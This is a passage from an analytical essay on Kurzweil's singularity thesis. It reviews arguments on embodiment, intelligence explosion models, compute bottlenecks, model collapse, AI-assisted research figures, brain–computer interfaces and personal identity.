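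Neural networks avoid Dreyfus's main objection because they learn from examples, so nobody has to write down what they learn. Dreyfus recognised this, and in 1988 he and Stuart welcomed the revival of networks as an alternative to rules, but they doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and people pick out the ones that matter given their bodies and purposes. Dreyfus illustrated the problem with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that was trained to detect tanks in photographs of forests but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. He thought a network might not generalise as people do unless it had a humanlike body and needs.

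Dreyfus died in 2017, three years before GPT-3. Language models can answer his questions about the waitress, though no programmer gave them the facts and they have no bodies. They learned from text by people who do have bodies, so the text already contained much of the human sense of what matters. This supports part of his account of where the knowledge comes from but counts against his claim that a machine could not acquire it secondhand.

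### Physical skill

Text is less helpful for handling a slippery plate or walking on an uneven floor, so robots are a better test of Dreyfus's argument. They have recently become very good at some athletic tasks. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes. The same month, *Nature* published results for Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, which won three of its five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. Ace learned in simulation, without being given rules for returning a spinning ball.

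The running robot had a planned route, however, and Ace plays one game on a court with cameras around it. Dreyfus was concerned with how people cope in ordinary places that nobody has prepared for them. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tried its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. Robots running it put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms, but they often made mistakes. At the BEHAVIOR challenge later that year, programs controlled a simulated robot in 50 household tasks. The winning program scored 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished tasks.

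These household results are about a year old, and robots learned to run quickly, so the results are poor evidence of a permanent limit. They do show that physical know-how has been much harder to automate than advanced mathematics. One likely reason is that the internet holds vast amounts of text but few records of what hands feel. If so, more data may close the gap. Dreyfus's argument would gain support if robots with ample experience still failed whenever a situation required a new judgement about what mattered.

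### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the broadest of the three arguments in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Their colleague William Rapaport sets out its structure in Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
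2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict its behaviour.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is the Singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one whose future depends on more than its last few steps and whose behaviour can't be averaged without losing information. They contrast it with a "logic system", which follows strict rules that make it almost exactly predictable. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

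Rapaport objects most strongly to the third premise. He distinguishes simulating an ability, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means producing them in the same way. Most AI researchers need only to simulate abilities. Two programs can sort the same list by different procedures, and people learned to fly without copying feathers. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who argue that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do. Without the third premise, human-level AI could be possible even if the brain is impossible to model. Language models fit his objection well, since their developers did not start from a model of the brain.

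Rapaport also finds two meanings of "cannot" in the fourth premise. Landgrebe and Smith assert that a mathematical model of a complex system is logically impossible, but most of their evidence shows only that no known method produces one. They rule out future methods partly by citing physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport points out that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus. To establish logical impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would need something like Turing's proof that no program can determine whether any given program will stop, and they do not offer one.

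The closest they come is the remark that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport reads this as a claim about computing time, but it sounds more like chaos, in which a small initial error ε grows as

ε·e^(λt),

where λ measures how fast nearby paths separate. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely then delays the failure of a forecast by only 2.3/λ. This may well stop anyone from predicting what a particular brain will do next week. An intelligent machine doesn't need to make that prediction, though. A weather model cannot forecast the rain on a given day next year, but it can produce perfectly realistic weather.

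Landgrebe and Smith also hold machines to a standard that people cannot meet. They hold that a self-driving car needs the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers have no such proof, and that the test should be whether the cars have fewer serious accidents. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company analysed its own record and chose where its cars would operate, but traffic is a complex system, and the cars handle it using imperfect models. Rapaport thinks that any model has to leave things out, and that both people and machines can act only because their models do.

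The mathematics results matter less here, because formal proofs belong to logic systems, where Landgrebe and Smith expect computers to do well. Conversation is a better test, because they call mastery of language necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. They wrote that nobody could "even begin to collect" the data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Developers have since trained networks that do so in most conversations, though not in all. Landgrebe and Smith can say that this still falls short of mastery, but people misread one another too, so no human has mastered language if mastery allows no failures. Rapaport was also too cautious. In 2023 he thought that programs like ChatGPT had no real ability to reason or plan, and that developers would have to combine them with hand-built symbolic systems. Developers have since improved the programs' reasoning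 a great deal, mainly through further training, although the most trustworthy mathematical results are still those that Lean, a symbolic system, has checked.

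## From human-level to superhuman machines

Kurzweil's fourth premise is that if engineers build a machine as capable as a person, machines would then far surpass people. He supports it with a list of advantages that computers already have. I. J. Good argued instead from a machine's ability to design other machines, and the philosopher David Chalmers later broke Good's argument into steps that critics can dispute separately.

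### Speed, self-design and Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil combines the strengths of computers with those of the human mind. Computers are much faster, can recall billions of facts exactly, and can pass on skills at once, whereas every child has to learn a language from the beginning. Kurzweil's team spent years training one computer to recognise speech from thousands of hours of recordings, after which anyone could download what it had learned in seconds.

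Copying matters because training a program takes far more computing than running it. If one H100 chip can do a brain's work, a company that trains a program on a thousand of them can run a thousand copies of it, memory permitting. But a thousand fast copies of an ordinary researcher are only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Kurzweil needs machines that improve their own designs if they are to become qualitatively smarter than people.

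In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people could, and its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

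Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees the first improvement but not the later ones. If people designed the first such machine, and it designs machines better than people can, it can design one better than itself. But the new machine might be only slightly better. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 73 generations bring a thousandfold gain. If the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, every machine still improves on its maker, but the total gain never reaches 22 per cent.

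Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

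Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, so Searle's objection does not apply. He allows centuries for the first step, human-level AI, and decades for each later step. Kurzweil's sixteen years between human-level machines and the Singularity are well within that timetable. Chalmers was much more cautious than Kurzweil about when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

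Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. This qualification does not make the argument trivial, because if machines tried to design better ones and could not, the second or third premise would be false and no defeater would be involved. Prinz (2013) objects that the most serious problem is that human life may end before any singularity. That would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, so it affects whether AI++ will ever exist but does not refute Chalmers's conditional conclusion.

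The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers expects them to use an extendible method, one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). Having children is not extendible. Copying a brain may not be either, because a better copy is only closer to the original. Training is more promising, since developers have repeatedly produced more capable programs by using larger networks and more computing power. The method behind language models therefore supports this premise better than the brain scans Kurzweil was counting on.

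For the third premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could then design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. This assumption rules out the series of shrinking gains. Chalmers defends it by comparing Turing with an average person, who was only modestly less intelligent but invented nothing of importance, while Turing helped to invent the computer. The comparison shows that a small advantage can matter a great deal when a major discovery is within reach, but it is little evidence for the thesis in a field whose easier discoveries have already been made.

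### Growth that feeds on itself

Economists and computer scientists express the same dispute in an equation, which Ord examines in detail:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. As with knowledge in Kurzweil's model of computing, growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1 and exponential if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at the time

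t* = A0^(1−r)/(k·(r − 1)),

where A0 is the starting level. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use this formula as an upper limit on how long a runaway process would take if it grew at least this fast.

The value of r comes from Jones's equation for research. In its full form, the equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

As before, β measures how quickly research gets harder. The added exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers L speeds up progress by only 41 per cent.

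Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for their efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many of them. With C for the amount of computing, L = C·A. Substituting gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β),

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β.

If chips did the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of chip density would supply 100 per cent more researchers, while the next doubling would need only about 15 per cent more. The historical data, which count against Kurzweil when people do the research, would then put r well above 1. The calculation leaves out factories and experiments, which also limit progress. It also describes growing numbers of equally intelligent researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

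Kurzweil preferred an equation without an infinity. According to Ord, he proposed the following in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec:

dA/dt = k·A·log A

One model that produces double-exponential growth assumes that AI researchers learn from one another, so each contributes more as their number, A, grows, in proportion to log A. The solution is A0^(e^(kt)), where A0 is the starting number, and it has the same form as the curve Kurzweil fitted to the price of computing. In this model A stays finite at any given time, which is consistent with Kurzweil's view, since he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

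The table compares four cases that start at 1 and initially grow at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The column for Kurzweil's equation uses 1 + log A instead of log A to give it the same start.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | Kurzweil's form | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 5.57 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 32.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 415 | 1,600 |
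| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | 595 | infinite |
| 5 | 5.06 | 12.2 | 72,000 | – |

After one year the curves are still close together, and the one that later reaches infinity is not yet the highest. Ord shows more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion.

### How long each cycle takes

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple example of growth to infinity in 1985. Computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. Once machines do the research, each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next one. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, ½ a year and so on, and

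2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

so speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. To keep to that schedule, the machines would have to complete the eleventh doubling in 17 hours and the twenty-first in a minute. A chip takes months to pass through a factory.

Moravec later noticed that speed does not have to double every time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first cycle takes two years, infinitely many cycles fit into about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the cycles take 2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ + … years, a sum that grows without limit.

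In August 2026 Ord generalised this into a theorem. He points out that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI developers work in cycles, designing a system, building it, and using it to help build the next. When improvement comes in cycles, capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and the total improvement grows without limit.

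The first condition is much harder to meet. No rate of improvement makes up for cycles that stay long. Suppose each cycle takes six months and squares the capability of the last system, starting from 2. Capability grows from 2 to 4, 16 and 256, and after ten years it reaches 2 to the power of about a million, which is still finite. But a system that gained the same small amount in every cycle would reach infinity in a finite time if its cycles shortened quickly enough.

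Ord doubts that developers can keep shortening the cycles of improvement indefinitely. A new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the software that supplies its instructions and tools, but those gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. He therefore expects growth to speed up while machines replace human labour, continue exponentially at a faster rate than before once the cycles reach their minimum length, and eventually level off.

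Ord's theorem supports Kurzweil's view that growth stays finite, but it doesn't imply that growth will be slow. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress. The theorem also doesn't support any particular date. At two cycles a year, Kurzweil's sixteen years contain 32 cycles. Each would have to nearly double capability to produce a billionfold gain, the multiple of human brainpower that he associates with 2045.

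Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when gains start to build on each other at all. His test works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how much a better AI system raises the productivity of research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. An improvement leads to larger improvements in later cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. Burtsev credits Tom Cunningham and colleagues with independently deriving a closely related threshold from economic measures of feedback.

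A laboratory that hires more people or buys more computers can progress faster without changing R. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that AI is amplifying itself, and the amplification may begin before anyone notices progress speeding up. The speed of amplification depends on the cycle time τ, since the extra gain cannot grow faster than ln R/τ. With R at 1.5, the extra gain takes at least ten months to double if a cycle lasts six months, and at least seven weeks if a cycle lasts one month. Burtsev adds that σ may rise as a line of research runs out, which would bring R back below 1 and end the amplification.

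Laboratories can also cross the threshold together. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work but gain another 0.5 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but their combined R is 1.2.

### Thorstad's five objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow, and gives five reasons to doubt it.

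In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need very good evidence, since fast growth usually ends. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Asking for such strong evidence is fair for Bostrom's model, but less so for the claims of Chalmers and Kurzweil. Thorstad himself calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Chalmers allows that much time, and Kurzweil allows nearly as much.

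His second objection is that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The reply is that progress in AI also adds research capacity, because a better system can do more of the next round of work. The question is then whether research capacity grows faster than ideas get harder to find, that is, whether λ exceeds β. Ege Erdil and colleagues looked at evidence from several fields in 2024 and found it mixed.

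Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. The slowest essential part of research limits how fast the rest can go, so if machines speed up everything except one-tenth of the work, research as a whole goes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to infinite growth but a weaker one to superhuman machines, since doing ten years of research in one year would still be extraordinary. The machines might also find ways to do without the slow part.

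The fourth issue is physical limits. Some parts of a transistor are now only a few atoms across, and chips need more and more power and increasingly expensive factories. But the brain shows that current chips are far from the best that physics allows. An H100 uses about 700 watts to perform 10^15 operations per second. If that is enough to do a brain's work, the brain does the same work on about 20 watts. Software can also improve without new chips.

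The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. By one measure, hardware improved 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it would be strange to say that machines became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a program's Elo rating. One reply, drawn from Ord's discussion of scales, is that Elo is logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

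That reply also damages the thesis it is meant to defend, because if nobody can say which scale is right, the claim that a machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person has no definite meaning. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse avoids the number but is just as vague about the size of the gap. Defenders do better to describe what the machines would do, such as complete in a week a research programme that would take human scientists fifty years.

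### Whether intelligence can grow on its own

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the view of intelligence behind all these equations in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and is always specialised for the problems they present, rather than being a quantity inside a brain that its owner can increase. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long, that children who grow up without human company do not invent civilisation, and that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom achieve exceptional things.

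Chollet thinks most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books and tools. Civilisation as a whole improves itself, since scientists use each discovery to make the next. Yet he thinks science progresses at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially, because they run into bottlenecks and spend more effort on communication. He expects AI to contribute to this process without making it explode.

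Yudkowsky replied to Chollet the same year that chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to do science, so the brain matters as well as the surroundings. He added that human brains evolved to solve problems on the savannah but were good enough to get people to the moon, an environment they had never encountered. Both observations count against the claim that intelligence is narrowly specialised.

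Chollet's point about culture has also lost some of its force. Unlike a child raised by wolves, a language model starts with much of what civilisation has written down, and it can use search engines and laboratory software. His argument about science as a whole is better because it does not depend on claims about single minds. If it is right, thousands of brilliant machines would meet the same obstacles as thousands of brilliant people. Whether they do will depend largely on the experiments they have to run.

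### Experiments and self-training

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as thought. If machines supplied unlimited thought but the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well thought could replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus applied to the whole economy. If thought and computing power carry equal weight, and thought increases a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed, effective research effort rises about 35 times with an elasticity of 2.58 but less than doubles with an elasticity of 0.5.

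Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers' work from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that careful thought can largely replace computing.

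Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current systems. Because those systems grew quickly, such experiments became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This model's estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means extra thought is nearly useless without extra experiments. In that case, machines could set off an explosion without more chips only if research got easier as it went on. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion on their own.

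The data can't show which model is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Which model is right depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the scale reliably predicts full-scale results, a clever researcher can make a lot of progress with few chips.

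Training data might also set a limit. A model can write endless text for its successor to learn from, but Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this does not by itself produce improvement. A successor that only learns to imitate its predecessor's output can at best become an identical copy. With a finite sample it is usually worse, because rare cases drop out, a degradation researchers call model collapse. In the paper's simple model, where each generation learns only from N samples of the previous generation's output, an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity is lost each time. With 1,000 samples, half is gone after about 690 generations.

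A surprisingly small amount of outside information can prevent it. If the share of outside data falls as ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the original error still shrinks to zero, but if it falls as ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains permanently. The outside information does not have to be human writing. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins, and a program that writes proofs can learn from Lean, which rejects invalid proofs.

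Model collapse is therefore not a general barrier to self-improvement. Zenil and colleagues think the real difficulty comes when machines have to improve their own standards of success as well as their answers. Checkers can verify answers in mathematics and much of programming, but AI researchers have no comparable way to decide which of a hundred plausible projects is worth a year of computing.

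### AI systems in AI research

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September Anthropic published a broader measure, rating Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to make the September ratings.

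Anthropic also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would be finished only 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do at least half of the work to double the pace this way, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

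OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, describes a similar stage. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

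The division of labour is much as researchers had expected. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Some thought recognising the few good ideas was harder than producing ideas. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data.

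Only two of the 25 participants in a study by Field and colleagues clearly dismissed the possibility of AI systems recursively improving themselves, but 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth. Most participants from leading AI companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers thought academics had not seen how quickly the field was moving. Sceptics answered that companies have an incentive to impress investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited partly through personal contacts, so neither group is a random sample.

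One participant, from a leading company, suggested dating the change by METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He thought perhaps five more doublings would bring systems to 40-hour tasks. In 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers higher estimates unreliable with its current tasks. Ord warns that even an infinite score would show only perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR sets. A system with that score could still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or having an original idea.

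In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a joint paper on the pace of AI progress. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be a year before Kurzweil's date for human-level machines. Such automation would also let researchers test the proportionality thesis directly, by comparing how much each new system improves on the one that helped design it.

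## The hopeful version: people merge with machines

Kurzweil's fifth premise is that people will merge with superhuman machines, and that the result will on balance be good. He sees the merger as one stage in a history of the universe that he divides into six epochs, each with a new way of storing and processing information. Kurzweil gave them these titles in 2005:

1. Physics and chemistry. Atoms join into molecules, and those built on carbon can hold a great deal of information.
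2. Biology and DNA. Living things store their own design in a molecule.
3. Brains. Animals gather and use information during their lives.
4. Technology. Humans keep information outside their heads, first on papyrus and later on hard drives.
5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence.
6. The universe wakes up. Intelligence spreads into space and turns ordinary matter into computers.

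Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and he writes in his 2024 book that this will bring humanity from the fourth epoch to the fifth. He told Big Think that the fifth epoch also requires nanotechnology to put the machine's intelligence inside people's bodies and brains.

### Robots in the capillaries

The link would consist of nanobots, which Kurzweil usually describes as the size of blood cells. In a 2024 interview quoted by PC Gamer, however, he called them "robots the size of molecules". People would inject or swallow them, and they would reach the brain through its capillaries. There they would detect, trigger or suppress the firing of nearby neurons and communicate with one another by radio. As evidence that electronics can detect and control a neuron's firing without touching it, Kurzweil cited "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute, which scientists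 had used to control the movements of a living leech.

The nanobots would create virtual reality by blocking the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin and substituting others. They would also intercept commands to the muscles, so that only a virtual body moved. In the 2030s, they would increase intelligence by connecting the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud. Kurzweil compares this to the growth of the human neocortex about two million years ago, but he told MIT Sloan that the skull would no longer limit its size.

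He expects the nonbiological part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part once the link exists, and many millions of times by 2045. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes ten doublings. At his current figure of sixteen months per doubling, that is just over thirteen years, so the link would have to work by about 2032. The gain is also in computing power, and chess programs show that this need not bring an equal gain in ability.

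### Longer lives and less work

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which it adds at least a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes. If L is remaining life expectancy and g is the number of years that medicine adds per calendar year, then

dL/dt = g − 1,

and L stops shrinking when g reaches 1. In a 2024 talk quoted in Adam Becker's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of a critical book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future, Kurzweil said that diligent people would reach this point by 2029. After that they would grow biologically younger.

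An American aged 65 could expect about 14 more years of life in 1960 and nearly 20 in 2024. Life expectancy at 65 therefore rose by about one month per calendar year, and that gain would have to grow roughly twelvefold, to a full year per calendar year, by 2029. Kurzweil expects such a jump because he thinks AI can discover treatments by simulating biology. But researchers can confirm that a treatment adds decades of life only by following patients for decades, unless they find a marker of ageing that reliably predicts death. In 2009, Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty.

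People who stopped ageing would still die of accidents, violence or illness. If everyone kept a death rate of one in a thousand a year, close to that of a young American adult, 61 per cent would live at least another 500 years. Kurzweil's remedy is to back up the brain. He said in 2024 that by 2045 it would be possible to recreate everything that had been in a person's brain, even if a bomb had destroyed the person.

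He is also hopeful about work. In 2001 he argued that automation had spent two centuries removing jobs from the bottom of the skill ladder and adding better-paid ones at the top, while schools and universities helped people to climb it. He was still unworried in a *Fortune* interview, *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017). By 2024 he accepted that many workers would suffer. He expected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to begin in the 2030s. He thought it would be too small at first but adequate later, as machines made goods abundant.

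A machine that matched the best humans at every job would leave people no better jobs to move up to, unless people improved as well. Kurzweil's optimism therefore depends heavily on the merger. He writes that AI will extend people rather than compete with them. If the superintelligence is humanity itself, enhanced by machines, it cannot replace humanity, and nobody has to persuade it to treat people kindly.

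By Kurzweil's own dates, however, human-level machines arrive in 2029 and the link between brain and machine comes some years later, so for a time people would face capable machines that they had not merged with. Once the machine part had a million times the capacity of the biological part, the brain would be doing about a millionth of the thinking. The person would still be in charge only if the machine part pursued that person's aims. Kurzweil calls the added intelligence human because human civilisation produced it, but people have also produced many things that harm them, so they would still need to give the machine acceptable goals even if they merged with it.

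### What implants do in 2026

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes the best-known brain–computer interface, a device that lets someone control a computer with brain activity. A surgeon opens the skull, and a robot inserts threads carrying about a thousand electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Software turns the signals they pick up into movements of a cursor or robotic arm.

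Neuralink's first participant received the implant in January 2024. By September 2025 there were twelve, who had used it for more than 15,000 hours over a combined 2,000 days, according to heise online's *Twelve people have now been implanted with Musk's Neuralink*. That averages about seven and a half hours a day per participant, which suggests they find it useful, though heise notes that the company has published little about results. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 21 participants in January 2026, and Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* reports a later total of 26.

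All the trials aim to restore abilities that people have lost. Seven people had the operation at UCLH, a London hospital trust, in late 2025. UCLH (2026) describes a medical student who lost the use of his limbs in a diving accident and can now use a computer and a phone. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that an implant with 256 electrodes let a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer, with about 97 per cent of his words correct. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink still has to run a pivotal trial before regulators can approve its device, and the company plans to explore enhancement only after the implant has proved consistently safe.

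Kurzweil wants contact with the brain at billions of points. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from a thousand electrodes to a billion requires 20 doublings, which would take 140 years at that rate. To reach a billion in ten years, engineers would have to double the number every six months.

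More contacts might not help much either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If so, the brain's speed would limit the use of a fast connection to the cloud, and nearly all the extra thinking would have to happen in the machine.

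Some devices already reach the brain through blood vessels, the route Kurzweil proposed. The company Synchron threads a mesh of 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck to a large blood vessel beside the motor cortex, without opening the skull. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons, powered by near-infrared light from outside the head. This is the closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's scheme, but the devices do not compute or communicate with one another. The nanomedicines doctors use in people are mostly tiny particles that carry drugs.

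The number of robots is also a problem. A red blood cell has a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres, so ten billion robots of that size would take up less than a millilitre, which might fit in the brain's blood vessels. But Kurzweil sometimes speaks of trillions, and one trillion would take up 90 millilitres, more than all the blood in the brain.

He expects them to reach such numbers by copying themselves, an idea he shares with the engineer Eric Drexler, who in 1986 proposed "molecular assemblers" that would build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. In a 2003 debate, the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. Fraser Stoddart, who won a Nobel prize for work on molecular machines, told Becker that shrinking the machinery of a factory to that scale is "never going to work", though he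 expects doctors to eventually use other kinds of molecular machines.

Kurzweil replied that Smalley had confused what nobody can do today with what is impossible. That is unfair, because Smalley gave chemical reasons for his objection. But his objection is to assemblers, and Sarkar's group made its devices with methods from chip manufacturing. Small machines in the brain may therefore be possible without Drexler's technology, but making trillions of them would be much harder.

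Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that brain–computer interfaces were behind his schedule and blamed safety concerns. He hopes that computers will soon simulate the brain well enough for engineers to test devices without endangering people. Becker points out that building such a simulation would require the detailed brain scans that the devices are supposed to provide.

### The copy and the replacement

Even if the engineering worked, the promise of survival would have to pass a test that Kurzweil himself devised. He argues that he cannot be a particular set of particles, because the particles in his body change within weeks. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream. If a person is a pattern, an accurate enough copy ought to be the same person. He would accept a copy that differed from him no more than he changes in a minute.

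Kurzweil then imagines that someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds a second Ray with all his memories. In the morning they tell him the good news that they no longer need his old body and brain. Kurzweil says he would object, since he is still there and might never have known about the copy. The copy must be someone else, and destroying the original would kill him even if his friends never noticed.

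Suppose instead that surgeons replace Ray's neurons a few at a time with artificial ones that do the same job. After each operation he feels like the same man, his friends agree, and there is never a second Ray. Yet in the end his biological brain is gone and a machine has his pattern, the same result as scanning him and destroying the original.

Four claims lie behind these judgements, and they cannot all be true:

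1. The copy made from the scan is not the original person.
2. Replacing a few neurons does not turn someone into a different person.
3. If no step in a series changes who someone is, the whole series does not either.
4. Who someone is depends only on their present make-up, which is the same for the copy and for the man with the replaced brain.

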